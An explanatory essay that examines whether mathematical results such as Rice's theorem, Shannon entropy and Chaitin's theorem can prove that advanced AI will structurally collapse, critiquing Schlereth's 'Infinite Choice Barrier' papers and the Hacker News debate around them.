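# Can formal results show that advanced AI systems will collapse for structural reasons?

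## What a proof of structural collapse would have to show

In debates about artificial intelligence, structural collapse is a breakdown that results from how developers build or train a system and that more data or computing power would not prevent. Several authors argue that advanced AI faces such a breakdown, and some support this with mathematics, such as theorems about what computer programs can decide or what happens to a model that learns from its own output. Their arguments usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, sometimes in ways that matter.

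In June 2025, a user called ICBTheory presented one of the blunter versions of this claim on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The paper, *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2*, claims to prove that AGI systems "will structurally collapse under certain semantic conditions" because of how entropy, a measure of uncertainty, behaves, rather than because they lack computing power. A reader objected that the central step was "a metaphor, not a theorem", and ICBTheory replied that formal proofs in an appendix supported it. Settling that dispute would take a close look at the paper, but the exchange raises the general question of what anyone would have to show before a piece of mathematics counted as proof that a real AI system will break down.

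### Four claims under one name

People who argue that mathematics rules out advanced AI may mean any of these:

- Nobody can build the system.
- The system gives wrong answers on some inputs.
- The system gets worse over time.
- Nobody can verify that the system behaves as it should.

Each needs its own proof, and a proof of one is rarely a proof of another.

The claim that nobody can build AGI can mean that it is impossible in principle or only that it is impossible with current techniques. Landgrebe and Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to the book, objects that this shows only a practical impossibility, relative to current mathematical techniques, and that a machine may not need a perfect model. The objection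 seems right as far as it goes. A better technique can remove a practical barrier, so the barrier isn't structural.

The claim that a system errs on some inputs is much weaker, since it is true of every person and most useful software. *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, an essay by Schlereth, who also wrote the June 2025 paper, states a theorem of this type. For any policy (a program that maps each problem to an answer) and any margin of error ε, there is a problem on which the policy misses the best answer by at least ε. The essay concludes that AGI, defined as performance at or above human level on all cognitive tasks, is "uncomputable", but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. One would also have to show that people do better on the problems the program gets wrong. The essay asserts that they sometimes do, with Einstein as an example, but the theorem doesn't support this extra premise.

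The best-known example of decline over time is model collapse, in which models lose quality or diversity as they are trained over many rounds on the output of earlier models. A proof of such decline covers one training procedure, so developers who use a different procedure may avoid the decline.

On verification, the main theorem in Gumbau Mezquita's (2026) *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* rules out a perfect safety checker for highly expressive AGI. Any checking program will, on some systems, make a mistake, fail to certify a system that is safe, or need an unfeasible amount of time. Gumbau Mezquita calls this limit "structural, not statistical", but it is a limit on what the checker can do. A system that nobody can certify might behave perfectly for as long as it runs, and Gumbau Mezquita allows for safe systems whose safety can't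 be proved within a given set of axioms. The lack of certification may be an excellent reason not to deploy a system, but it is no reason to expect the system to collapse.

### The parts of a formal claim

A formal result is a statement proved from explicit definitions and assumptions. Applying it to a machine also requires a bridging assumption, the non-mathematical claim that the machine meets the theorem's conditions. A complete argument therefore has four parts (definitions, assumptions, derivation and bridging assumption), and it fails if any of them is faulty.

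The last part can fail even when the others are correct. Suppose a program sets a counter x to 0 and keeps adding 1 to x as long as x + 1 is greater than x. By definition, x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the program stops when x + 1 is no longer greater than x. The assumption is that the machine carries out the instruction exactly as written. The derivation is that x + 1 is greater than x for every natural number, so the program never stops.

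That proof is valid. But suppose the program runs on a machine that stores x in eight bits, which hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so that 255 + 1 gives 0. After 255 additions the condition fails and the program stops. The theorem is still true of the natural numbers, but the stored x was not one, and even a careful rereading of the derivation would not have revealed that mistake.

Physicists have long experience of this gap. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a "no-go theorem" in quantum theory as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that physicists must give up at least one of the assumptions. The theorem alone doesn't tell them which. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro 2015) argues that even John Bell's inequalities, which limit the correlations that any locally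 causal description can produce, are general constraints rather than no-go theorems in themselves, and that stating them isn't enough to rule anything out. According to *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), the paper in which Bell proved his own theorem opens by discussing why the existing no-go theorems were far from showing what their supporters thought they showed.

In arguments about AI, the bridging assumption is often part of a definition. Gumbau Mezquita defines a genuine AGI as Turing-complete (able to run any program, given unlimited memory and time) and capable of open-ended self-modification. The classical theorems about programs then apply to AGI automatically. But the definition leaves open whether a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks needs those two properties in the unlimited sense that the theorems require. Physical computers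 have finite memory, and people presumably do too.

### What each kind of result supports

A worst-case result proves that some input causes failure, but doesn't show how common such inputs are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several of these results, including a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that the running time of every known method grows explosively with the size of the network on the hardest cases. Großmann isn't optimistic about guarantees, but warns that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. They count against a general procedure for certifying any system under open-ended conditions.

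Rare failures can still matter because they add up at large scale, as Großmann also points out. A system that fails once in a million requests and handles a billion requests a day fails a thousand times daily. But this calculation needs a failure rate, which a worst-case proof doesn't supply.

An average-case result is a proof about the expected error when inputs follow a specified distribution. It supports claims about how often a system fails as long as real inputs follow that distribution. Suppose a quiz program stores answers to a million questions, and one answer is wrong. If users pick questions evenly, the error rate is one in a million. If half of the users ask the question with the wrong answer, perhaps because they have heard about it, the error rate is one in two, even though the program hasn't changed.

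Asymptotic results describe what happens as the number of steps, the size or the time grows without limit. They support a forecast about a real system only together with a rate, or at least a bound that becomes restrictive within a realistic number of steps. For example, accuracy tends to zero as the number of steps n grows both in a system whose accuracy halves at every step and in one whose accuracy falls as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of n. The first system is down to about 0.1% after ten steps. The second is still at 10% after some 22,000 steps and would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 1%, more than any machine will ever take.

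### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Undecidability is easy to misread. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single program answers it correctly for every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

Textbooks credit the proof to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a checker H always predicts correctly whether a program will stop. We can then write a program G that runs H on G's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H returns "stops", G goes into an endless loop; if H returns "runs for ever", G stops. Either way H is wrong about G, so no such checker can exist.

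The proof shows that every proposed termination checker fails on at least one program, but a checker can still be useful. Engineers have built checkers that may also return "unknown", and have used them to prove that certain Windows device drivers always finish their work. Some "unknown" answers will always remain, but the theorem doesn't determine how frequent they must be.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result about halting to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself, some of which are easy to check, such as whether a program is longer than a hundred lines.

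The property of always printing 0 shows how the proof works. Suppose a checker Z could recognise this property in every program. For any program A and input i, we can write a program T that runs A on i, discards A's output, and then prints 0. T always prints 0 if A stops on i, and prints nothing otherwise. We could therefore find out whether A stops on i by running Z on T. This would solve the halting problem for every A and i, which is impossible, so Z cannot exist.

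### Undecidable and nonexistent

No program can determine for every program whether it always prints 0. Many programs do, though, and in some cases this is easy to see, as with a program whose only instruction is "print 0". Rice added this qualification to his theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have. If no program had property P, the question would be trivially decidable, because a checker that always returned "no" would always be right. So nobody can use the theorem to show that no program has P, because that conclusion would contradict the theorem's premise.

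The proof sketch in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* seems to do this. It takes the property of being within ε of the best answer on every problem, calls it non-trivial, and cites Rice's theorem to conclude that it is undecidable. From this it infers that no computable policy has the property. But a property is non-trivial in Rice's sense only if some program has it, so the theorem applies only if the conclusion is false. There is a sound argument for a similar conclusion. If no program can compute all the correct answers, as with the halting problem, then every program gets some of them wrong. This again shows only that a system errs on some inputs, for one peculiar set of questions.

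Undecidability also applies only to infinite families of cases. Consider a single question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether one particular system will ever issue a certain command. One of two very stupid programs answers it correctly, the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no". People may have no idea which, but the question is not undecidable in the technical sense. (A single statement can resist proof from a given set of axioms, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. That is a different limit, although papers on AI often cite the two together.)

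*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs always satisfy a given test, called the judge function. It also describes how to build a model that always does. The construction takes any model that is guaranteed to finish its computation and runs the judge on each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a dummy output that the judge is known to accept, so the combined system satisfies the judge on every input. This system is slower and may be less accurate or unhelpful, and Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Still, the design shows that being unable to check every system does not imply that no system can pass.

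The same paper contains a problem that is decidable but impractical to solve by brute force. A network with a fixed number of layers and an input of L bits always finishes, so one could in principle try all 2^L inputs. For an input of just 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ trials, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods than brute force may help, and the paper points to one. Gumbau Mezquita also distinguishes questions that have no general method of solution from those whose method takes impossibly long, and uses "unverifiability" as an umbrella term for both. The distinction may not matter to an engineer with a deadline, but it matters for a claim of impossibility, because faster methods and narrower questions can make progress against an intractable problem.

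### Entropy and divergence

Other collapse arguments draw on information theory. Its basic quantity is Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty in a probability distribution. If outcome x has probability p(x), then

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P, as the average number of extra bits per outcome that a code designed for Q costs when outcomes really follow P.

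Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and high entropy does not in itself indicate a malfunction. A fair coin, for example, has the highest entropy a coin can have, but it is not defective. An argument that rising entropy will make a system fail therefore has to specify the distribution and its possible outcomes, and then give a separate reason why a system facing that distribution should fail. The reader who replied to ICBTheory on Hacker News thought that this connection was missing and that Shannon entropy has no bearing on whether an agent can invent new concepts.

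### What a proof checker certifies

ICBTheory replied by appealing to "formal Coq-style proofs". Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean are proof assistants. A mathematician writes the definitions, the axioms and each step of the argument in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. This checks the steps more strictly than a human referee realistically can. But "Coq-style" is vaguer, since an author can write a proof in Coq's notation that Coq has never accepted.

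Even a real machine-checked proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its axioms. Users can declare anything an axiom, so someone who declares that every AGI collapses can prove in one line that a particular AGI collapses, and Coq will accept it. Both programs can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and a sceptical reader should probably start with that list. Definitions need the same care. An author can call an infinite sum a "collapse", but a proof checker cannot determine whether such a sum would harm a machine. Coq would accept the proof about the counter x even though the eight-bit machine would stop.

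### What would count as evidence

Support for the bridging assumption therefore has to come from observation, which requires a measurable definition of collapse. Großmann explains that if nobody fixes an AI system's intended behaviour in advance, almost any bad outcome can later pass for a deviation from it, and the related word "misalignment" becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system has done nothing wrong by the knowledge of the time, but if Transformers much later contributed to severe harm, a purely retrospective standard would make it misaligned. "Collapse" can be misused in the same way if a wrong answer, a refusal and a long delay all count as instances. Collapse could usefully be defined, for example, as accuracy on a stated set of tasks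 dropping below a stated level once difficulty passes a stated point, and staying there when the system gets ten times the computing power. The last condition is needed because a failure that more computing power fixes is not structural.

The prediction also has to come before the result. ICBTheory cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study in which language models failed on harder puzzles, and noted that an earlier paper with the core idea had gone online on 1 June 2025, a few days before Apple's. The earlier date carries some weight, but a forecast can only fail if it names the systems, the tasks and the level of difficulty. It is much easier to notice afterwards that someone else's findings seem to fit. In the same post, ICBTheory asked readers whether the match was meaningful or a coincidence.

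A proof of structural collapse would also have to rule out other explanations. A model may fail on a long problem because it ran out of room for its answer, because it saw few such problems in training, or because the test was faulty. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since a structural limit would produce it too. To tell them apart, an experiment has to remove a suspected cause and check whether the model still fails.

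Finally, someone has to run the test on an existing system and repeat it as systems change. A commenter on the Hacker News thread objected to a passage in the June 2025 paper in which an AI endlessly analyses a delicate personal question without reaching an answer: "Which AI? ChatGPT just gives an answer." The models that ICBTheory named as breaking down, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025. If their failures are structural, later models of the same basic design should fail in the same places on the same tests. Successes there would make the ordinary explanations more likely.

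A failed prediction would not invalidate the mathematics. *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) explains that in physics, when an experiment falsifies a statement formally derived from a set of assumptions, those assumptions cannot all be true. For a collapse theorem, one of the assumptions is that the system under test meets the theorem's conditions. The claimant can give up that assumption and reply that the system was never a true AGI, unless the definition of AGI was also fixed before the test.

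## The claim that entropy makes general AI collapse

Max Schlereth, who wrote the June 2025 paper on entropy, has written a series of papers based on an idea he calls the Infinite Choice Barrier. He argues that in some decisions the relevant considerations multiply faster than any algorithm can weigh them, so the algorithm keeps calculating and never reaches an answer. Because AGI would have to handle such decisions, he concludes that it can't exist, however much computing power it gets.

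Schlereth brought the argument to Hacker News in May 2025 under the name mmschlereth. In *AGI Hits a Structural Wall* (2025), he wrote that no amount of scaling (larger models and more training) would get an AI past three limits: it can't produce meanings from outside its own conceptual frame, it can't compute a new frame, and its statistical reasoning breaks down where extreme events are common. Three days later he posted a paper, *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, that presented these limits as theorems. The June paper took up entropy, and later papers added arguments from complexity theory.

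### The theorem and its assumptions

In his essay on the barrier, Schlereth starts with a set X of problems, a policy π, and a function Φ that gives the best answer Φ(x) to each problem x. Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) measures how far the policy's answer falls from the best one. The theorem is that for any ε > 0, some x in X has Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε. It rests on three assumptions:

- X is "irreducibly infinite", which Schlereth explains as not recursively enumerable.
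- π is total and computable, so it is an algorithm that returns an answer to every problem.
- The loss function is "semantically non-trivial".

A set is recursively enumerable if some program can list its members so that each one eventually appears. The set of all finite strings of letters is recursively enumerable, because a program can list the strings in order of length. The set of all programs that run forever is not recursively enumerable, because a program that listed them could be used to solve the halting problem.

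Everything a user can type into a chatbot is a finite string, so X can meet the assumption only if it is a special selection of strings. Elsewhere in the essay, Schlereth makes X uncountable, a much stronger condition. An uncountable set, such as the real numbers, has too many members to fit in any list, even a list that no program could produce. Nobody could write down most of the problems in such a set, so neither machines nor people would have to answer them.

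The assumptions also fail to imply the conclusion. Let X be the set of programs that run for ever, and let the question about each program be how many characters its text contains. Let the loss be the difference between the policy's count and the true count. X is not recursively enumerable, but a policy that counts characters has zero loss on every problem in X. The theorem as stated is therefore false unless "semantically non-trivial" excludes this case. If it does, the theorem depends mostly on that phrase, which the essay leaves undefined.

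The phrase "for any ε" is a smaller mistake. If every answer scores either 0 for right or 1 for wrong, no answer can be off by 2. The claim is easy to fix by saying only that some error of a fixed size occurs.

The proof sketch has the flaw described in the previous section. Schlereth concludes from Rice's theorem that no optimal policy exists, but the theorem shows only that no program can recognise every optimal policy.

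A weaker theorem does hold. If Φ is uncomputable, meaning that no program returns Φ(x) for every x, then every program is wrong on infinitely many problems. If a program were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the right answers to those, and the patched program would compute Φ, which is impossible.

A program can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. One example is a set of yes-or-no problems numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the right answer is "no" except possibly at 10, 100, 1,000 and the other powers of ten. At the kth power of ten, the answer is "yes" if the kth program on a fixed list of all programs eventually stops, and "no" otherwise. No program can answer every problem correctly, since it would solve the halting problem. But a program that always prints "no" makes at most six mistakes in the first million problems, and at most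 100 in the first 10¹⁰⁰.

At the other extreme, suppose a fair coin decides every answer forever. With probability 1, the answers then form an uncomputable function, and every program gets half of them wrong in the long run. People can't predict coin tosses either. So uncomputability is compatible with an error rate of practically zero and with one of 50%, and anyone who wanted to use the system would need to know which rate applies.

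That comes close to an objection by ben_w, a commenter in the Hacker News thread on the June paper. ben_w thought the proof sounded like the No Free Lunch theorem, a 1990s result about learning algorithms. Under that theorem, if all possible problems get equal weight, every learning algorithm does equally well on average on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a learner sees ten yes-or-no answers and has to predict the eleventh. Half of the possible sequences that begin with those ten answers continue with "yes" and half with "no", so on average no method beats guessing. ben_w added that people can't learn such things either.

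Schlereth replied that No Free Lunch is about differences in performance between domains, whereas his barrier concerns problems that no algorithm can resolve. He is right that these are different claims. But No Free Lunch, though validly proved, has done little to hold back machine learning, because the problems people care about are far from an even sample of all possible problems. His reply also omits ben_w's point about people, which is harder to answer.

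### New concepts from old symbols

Schlereth argues that because an algorithm works with a finite set of symbols, Σ, it cannot form any concept that requires symbols outside Σ. He calls this semantic closure. His example is an AI trained only on Newtonian physics, which in his view could never arrive at the idea that time is relative.

But a finite alphabet doesn't limit anyone to a finite stock of ideas. With k symbols one can write kⁿ different strings of length n, and n has no upper limit. Computers store every text they hold with just two symbols. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity used the German alphabet and existing mathematical notation to introduce a new concept of time, describing in familiar words how to synchronise distant clocks with light signals. If Schlereth instead treated Σ as a list of concepts and stipulated that a system can never hold any others, the corollary would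 be true only because he had assumed it.

None of this means that a system will find the right string, because the hard part is recognising a good theory among bad ones. A program that prints all strings in order of length will eventually print a correct account of relativity, but it will also print an enormous amount of nonsense, and it has no means of separating the two.

In the abstract of Part II of a trilogy on the barrier, Schlereth (2025) claims that algorithms cannot recognise "frame-transcendent insights" because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. That theorem is about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For any consistent formal system of the usual kind, there is a number L such that the system can't prove, of any particular string, that its complexity is greater than L. The theorem therefore limits proofs that a string has no short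 description. Recognising that relativity is a good theory is a different task, which requires comparing its predictions with measurements. A successful theory also provides a short description of many observations.

*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, by ICBTheory, makes the related claim that most real-world problems are "fundamentally incompressible". This is true of most strings. Fewer than one in a thousand can be described in a way that saves 11 bits or more, because there are too few short programs. But real problems are not strings picked at random. If they were, science could not have made progress. Where data do have no pattern, people won't find one any more than an AI will.

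Schlereth extends the argument about symbols with a barrier to "frame innovation". Schlereth defines a frame as a pair (Σ, R), where R is a set of rules, and claims that a system can't build a frame whose symbols or rules go beyond its own. If R means the rules the machine follows, any ordinary computer is a counterexample. Its processor has a fixed set of instructions but runs programs whose rules the processor's designers never thought of. Turing described a universal machine of this kind in 1936. A program can also write another program and run it, so the new rules don't have to come from a person.

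If R means the concepts and laws of a theory, then the frame can change while the machine's own rules stay the same. A proof checker can switch from Euclid's axioms to those of a curved geometry without any change to its code. Brains are presumably similar, since their cells obeyed the same physical laws before and after the theory of relativity was developed.

Another of Schlereth's examples is an optimising program that analyses a failing media company and misses a solution that lies in real estate. The program might well miss that solution if nobody had given it data about the company's buildings, but a consultant without that data might miss it too.

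In Part II, Schlereth tries to unify his results with sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when pieces of local information fit together into a whole. He claims that "Gluing Failures" are mathematically necessary in irreducibly infinite decision spaces. Gluing can fail on an infinite space. For example, the function f(x) = x is bounded on every finite stretch of the number line, and these bounded pieces agree wherever they overlap, but together they form a function with no bound. This counts as a failure only because the combined function is required to be bounded. If the functions only have to be continuous, pieces that agree where they overlap always fit together on the same infinite line. An infinite space therefore doesn't make gluing fail by itself. The argument also needs a bridging assumption about how to represent meanings mathematically and why real meanings should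 behave that way.

### The two meanings of α

Schlereth's entropy argument concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common enough that the mean or variance may be infinite. He writes p(x) ∼ x^(−α) with α ≤ 1, takes the mean and variance to be infinite, and concludes that Shannon's entropy is undefined. From this he infers that prediction and compression are impossible and that learning can't converge. He says this affects the areas where general intelligence matters most, including social life, radical innovation and business decisions.

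The formula has two possible readings, and the argument fails on both. In the first, α is the exponent of the probability density, as written, and x can be any number from 1 upwards. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so some constant C must make the total area under C·x^(−α) equal to 1. When α = 1, the area under 1/x between 1 and N is ln N, which grows without limit as N does. For smaller α, the area under x^(−α) grows even faster. So when α ≤ 1, no value of C works, and the formula doesn't describe a probability distribution whose entropy could be calculated.

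The formula can work if the range is cut off. If the outcomes are the whole numbers from 1 to a million, with the probability of n proportional to 1/n, the mean and entropy are both finite. The mean is about 69,500, and the entropy is about 13.4 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for a million equally likely outcomes.

A more charitable reading takes α as the tail index, so that P(X > x), the chance of exceeding a given value x, falls roughly as x^(−α) and the density falls as x^(−α−1). An index of 1 or less makes the mean infinite, as in Schlereth's integrals, but it doesn't make the entropy infinite.

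Take p(n) = 6/(π²n²) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The tail index is 1. The mean is 6/π² times the sum of 1/n, which is infinite. But the entropy is

H = log₂(π²/6) + (12/π²) Σ (log₂ n)/n² ≈ 0.72 + 1.64 = 2.36 bits,

or about as much uncertainty as a fair choice among five options. To get the mean, one multiplies each probability by n; to get the entropy, one multiplies it by something that grows only like log n, which is small enough for the sum to converge. The same thing happens at every tail index above zero, although the entropy gets larger as the tail gets heavier:

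| p(n) proportional to | Tail index α | Mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1 | infinite | 2.36 bits |
| 1/n^1.5 | 0.5 | infinite | 4.64 bits |
| 1/n^1.1 | 0.1 | infinite | 18.4 bits |
| 1/(n log² n), from n = 2 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The last row shows that infinite entropy is possible. The sum of 1/(n log² n) is finite, so these are proper probabilities. But the terms of the entropy behave like 1/(n log n), and their sum is infinite. That sum diverges extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it has reached only about 6.2 by n = 10¹⁰⁰. Infinite entropy requires a tail heavier than that of any power law. Anyone who applies this case to an AI system has to show that the system faces such a distribution, and an infinite mean isn't enough to show it.

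Infinite entropy also would not stop a system from making decisions. It means that identifying the exact outcome would take infinitely many yes-or-no questions on average. But a system that only has to decide whether n is greater than 100 faces at most 1 bit of uncertainty, whatever the distribution of n.

Learning doesn't fail completely either. When the mean is infinite, the average of a growing sample never converges to a finite value, so forecasts that rely on averages will be very unreliable. But other quantities are easy to learn. Under the 1/n² distribution, for example, the outcome is 1 about 61% of the time, and the frequency in a sample of a thousand will usually be within three percentage points of that.

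Schlereth's claim that the training loss diverges is partly right. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average number of bits a model needs per outcome when outcomes follow the true distribution. Suppose the true distribution is the 1/n² distribution and the model assigns outcome n a probability of 2^(−n). The model then needs n bits for outcome n, so the average number of bits equals the mean of the distribution, which is infinite. A model that assigns n a probability of 1/(n(n+1)) needs only about 2.40 bits on average, barely more than the minimum of 2.36. The loss is infinite in the first case because the model gives extreme values far too little probability, and a better model makes it finite.

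Ordinary language models can't have infinite entropy at a single step because they choose each token, or fragment of text, from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 tokens, the entropy of each choice is at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits.

Heavy tails do matter when mistakes can be very harmful. If the harm from a mistake follows the 1/n² distribution, the expected harm is infinite whether a system errs once a day or once in a million years. Part III of Schlereth's series is about hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make. In a Hacker News discussion of that paper, he said that AI remains useful but that its autonomy in high-stakes domains is "mathematically unsafe". This claim seems easier to defend than one about collapse. But the same calculation applies to human decision-makers, who also err.

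### Can information raise uncertainty?

Schlereth calls his central claim IOpenER, for "Information Opens, Entropy Rises". Where α ≤ 1, he argues, adding information increases uncertainty, because "meaning itself keeps multiplying". This conflicts with a basic theorem of information theory. Let H(X) be the entropy of an unknown X, and let H(X|Y) be the average entropy that remains after one observes Y. Then

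H(X) − H(X|Y) = D(P(X,Y) ‖ P(X)P(Y)) ≥ 0

whenever H(X) is finite. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A divergence is never negative, so an observation can't raise entropy on average. Heavy tails make no difference to this.

A particular observation can raise uncertainty, though. Suppose a machine is broken on 100 days out of 10,000. An alarm sounds on all of those days, and also on 100 days when the machine is fine. Before checking the alarm, an engineer faces about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, since the machine almost certainly works. If the alarm sounds, the machine is equally likely to be broken or fine, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If it doesn't sound, the uncertainty drops to zero. The alarm sounds on only 2% of days, so the average uncertainty after checking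 is 0.02 bits, about a quarter of what it was before.

An observation with probability q can raise the entropy to at most H(X)/q, because a higher value would by itself push the average above H(X). So an observation with positive probability can't turn finite entropy into infinite entropy. If the entropy is infinite to begin with, an observation may leave it infinite but can't increase it.

Schlereth accepted part of this in his reply to WhitneyLand, the commenter who called the link between entropy and new concepts a metaphor. He agreed that over a fixed set of symbols, information reduces entropy when the outcomes are limited in number and unequally likely. The outcomes do not need to be unequally likely. A card drawn from a full deck has 52 equally likely values, which gives an entropy of 5.7 bits, and learning that the card is red reduces it by exactly one bit. Schlereth said his own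 claim extends Shannon's formalism to "semantic spaces" in which the set of symbols is unstable.

The best case for this is someone who learns of a new option. A doctor who thinks two diagnoses are equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty. A colleague mentions a third disease that fits the symptoms equally well, and the uncertainty rises to about 1.58 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the doctor had given the third disease no probability at all and has now switched to a different distribution. This happens to both people and machines, and it can be a serious problem. But the entropy is still finite, and the doctor is better off than before. To show that this leads to collapse, Schlereth would need a rule for how the set of options grows and a reason why the system can't cope with the growth.

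In his main illustration, a wife asks her husband whether he thinks she has gained weight. mita, in *AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, retells it from the first paper in the series. An imagined AI considers answering honestly, dodging skilfully or changing the subject affectionately. Each option depends on further factors, such as her tone and their past conversations, so the AI recalculates and gets further from an answer. According to mita, the paper presents this as a question with no answer. If so, it can't be an example of the barrier theorem, which requires a best answer Φ(x) for every problem.

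In the paper's version of the scene, each factor may open ten new considerations. Their number matters less than their weight. Suppose each new consideration matters a hundredth as much as the one that gave rise to it. Every round then has ten times as many considerations as the previous round, but a tenth of its total weight. After three rounds the AI has looked at 1,110 considerations, and the infinitely many that remain together weigh about one nine-thousandth as much as the original factor, so it can stop there. If each new consideration mattered at least a tenth as much as its parent, the total weight would grow without limit. The argument therefore needs an estimate of the weights and a reason why nobody could build in a time limit. One commenter asked why an AI couldn't give its best answer in the time available, as managers do.

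ben_w, who had asked which AI behaves like this, thought that Schlereth seemed to have imagined one instead of trying it. Schlereth took this as a question about whether the conversation had really happened, joked at some length about the safety of his marriage, and called the scene a "stylized, composite example". An invented scene can explain an idea perfectly well, but it is no evidence that AI systems get stuck. For evidence he points to Apple's study of language models on hard puzzles, which did test real systems.

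Schlereth suggested in the thread that compression fails beyond an entropy of about 20 bits, or a million outcomes. This can't be right as a general rule. A page of 3,000 English characters has an entropy of very roughly 3,000 bits, by Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, yet any file-compression program will shrink it. A single toss of a fair coin has an entropy of only 1 bit, and nobody can compress that. Compressibility depends on how far the entropy lies below the maximum for that number of outcomes.

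### The Coq formalisation

Schlereth's claims about machine-checking have grown stronger over time. In June 2025 he described the proofs in the appendix as "Coq-style". When he posted Part III, he wrote that the underlying theorems were formally verified in Coq and referred readers to Part II. In a May 2026 note on the abstract of Part II, he lists a separate work, PTAC v1.0, as a "Coq machine-verified formalization" with a public code repository.

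Even if Coq has accepted every line, the character-counting example still shows that the barrier theorem doesn't follow from the essay's three assumptions, read in the ordinary way. The 1/n² distribution also shows that a tail index of 1 doesn't imply infinite entropy. A working proof checker can't derive either the theorem or the implication from standard definitions alone, so a verified version must prove something weaker, define its terms differently, or add an axiom that supplies what is missing.

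Coq's Print Assumptions command would reveal such an axiom. An axiom stating that new information always enlarges the set of meanings, for example, would be the IOpenER claim itself, assumed without proof. People who rely on Coq professionally treat axioms as a routine concern. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), a guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria, includes a section on axioms and hypotheses in its recommendations for developers.

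### Why people would be exempt

A proof that no algorithm can have general intelligence proves too much if the same reasoning would rule out human minds, which supposedly have it. Several commenters in the frontpage copy of the thread made this point. vessenes felt generally intelligent and concluded that some sort of general intelligence must be possible. like_any_other asked whether the human brain transcends mathematics or whether humans are not generally intelligent.

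Schlereth replied that human reasoning faces the same barrier as an algorithm, since neither can get from Newton to Einstein by inference ("thinking IS the box"). He granted that if intelligence means inference and pattern recognition, AI is already more intelligent than people or soon will be. But people did get from Newton to Einstein, so he concluded that they must have some further ability, which "cannot possibly be something algorithmic". He saw no need to explain this ability, because he thought it was enough to prove that algorithms can't make such a step and to observe that people have.

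Past breakthroughs, however impressive, can't show that people do something uncomputable. Everything people have ever discovered fits into a finite collection of texts, and for any finite collection there is a program that prints it. Such a program wouldn't explain how Einstein worked. But to show that Einstein did what no algorithm could do, Schlereth would need independent evidence about the process in Einstein's head. Instead, he infers that the process was not algorithmic from the barrier theorem, which is the claim in dispute.

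The commenter mort96 built on the objection, arguing that if physical laws govern the whole human body and mathematics can describe those laws, then a computer could in principle simulate a body accurately enough for the simulation to be intelligent. mort96 allowed that intelligence might somehow depend on infinitely precise physical quantities, which no computer can reproduce, but would find that "extremely weird". Another commenter, moktonar, thought the answer depended on whether a computer can simulate quantum physics efficiently. Efficiency greatly affects the computing resources needed, but it matters less for a claim of impossibility, because a hopelessly slow simulation is still an algorithm.

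Schlereth answered that physical laws allow more than algorithmic thinking. That may be true, but nobody has demonstrated a physical process that solves the halting problem or anything like it. And as like_any_other replied, if brains used such a process, engineers might be able to build a machine that uses it too. The barrier would then apply only to digital computers, and another kind of artificial intelligence could avoid it.

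Some commenters recognised an older argument here, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be such a system. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way to know whether a system complicated enough to model their own minds is consistent. Penrose proposed that quantum processes in microtubules, which are protein structures in the brain, might enable the non-algorithmic thinking that his argument requires.

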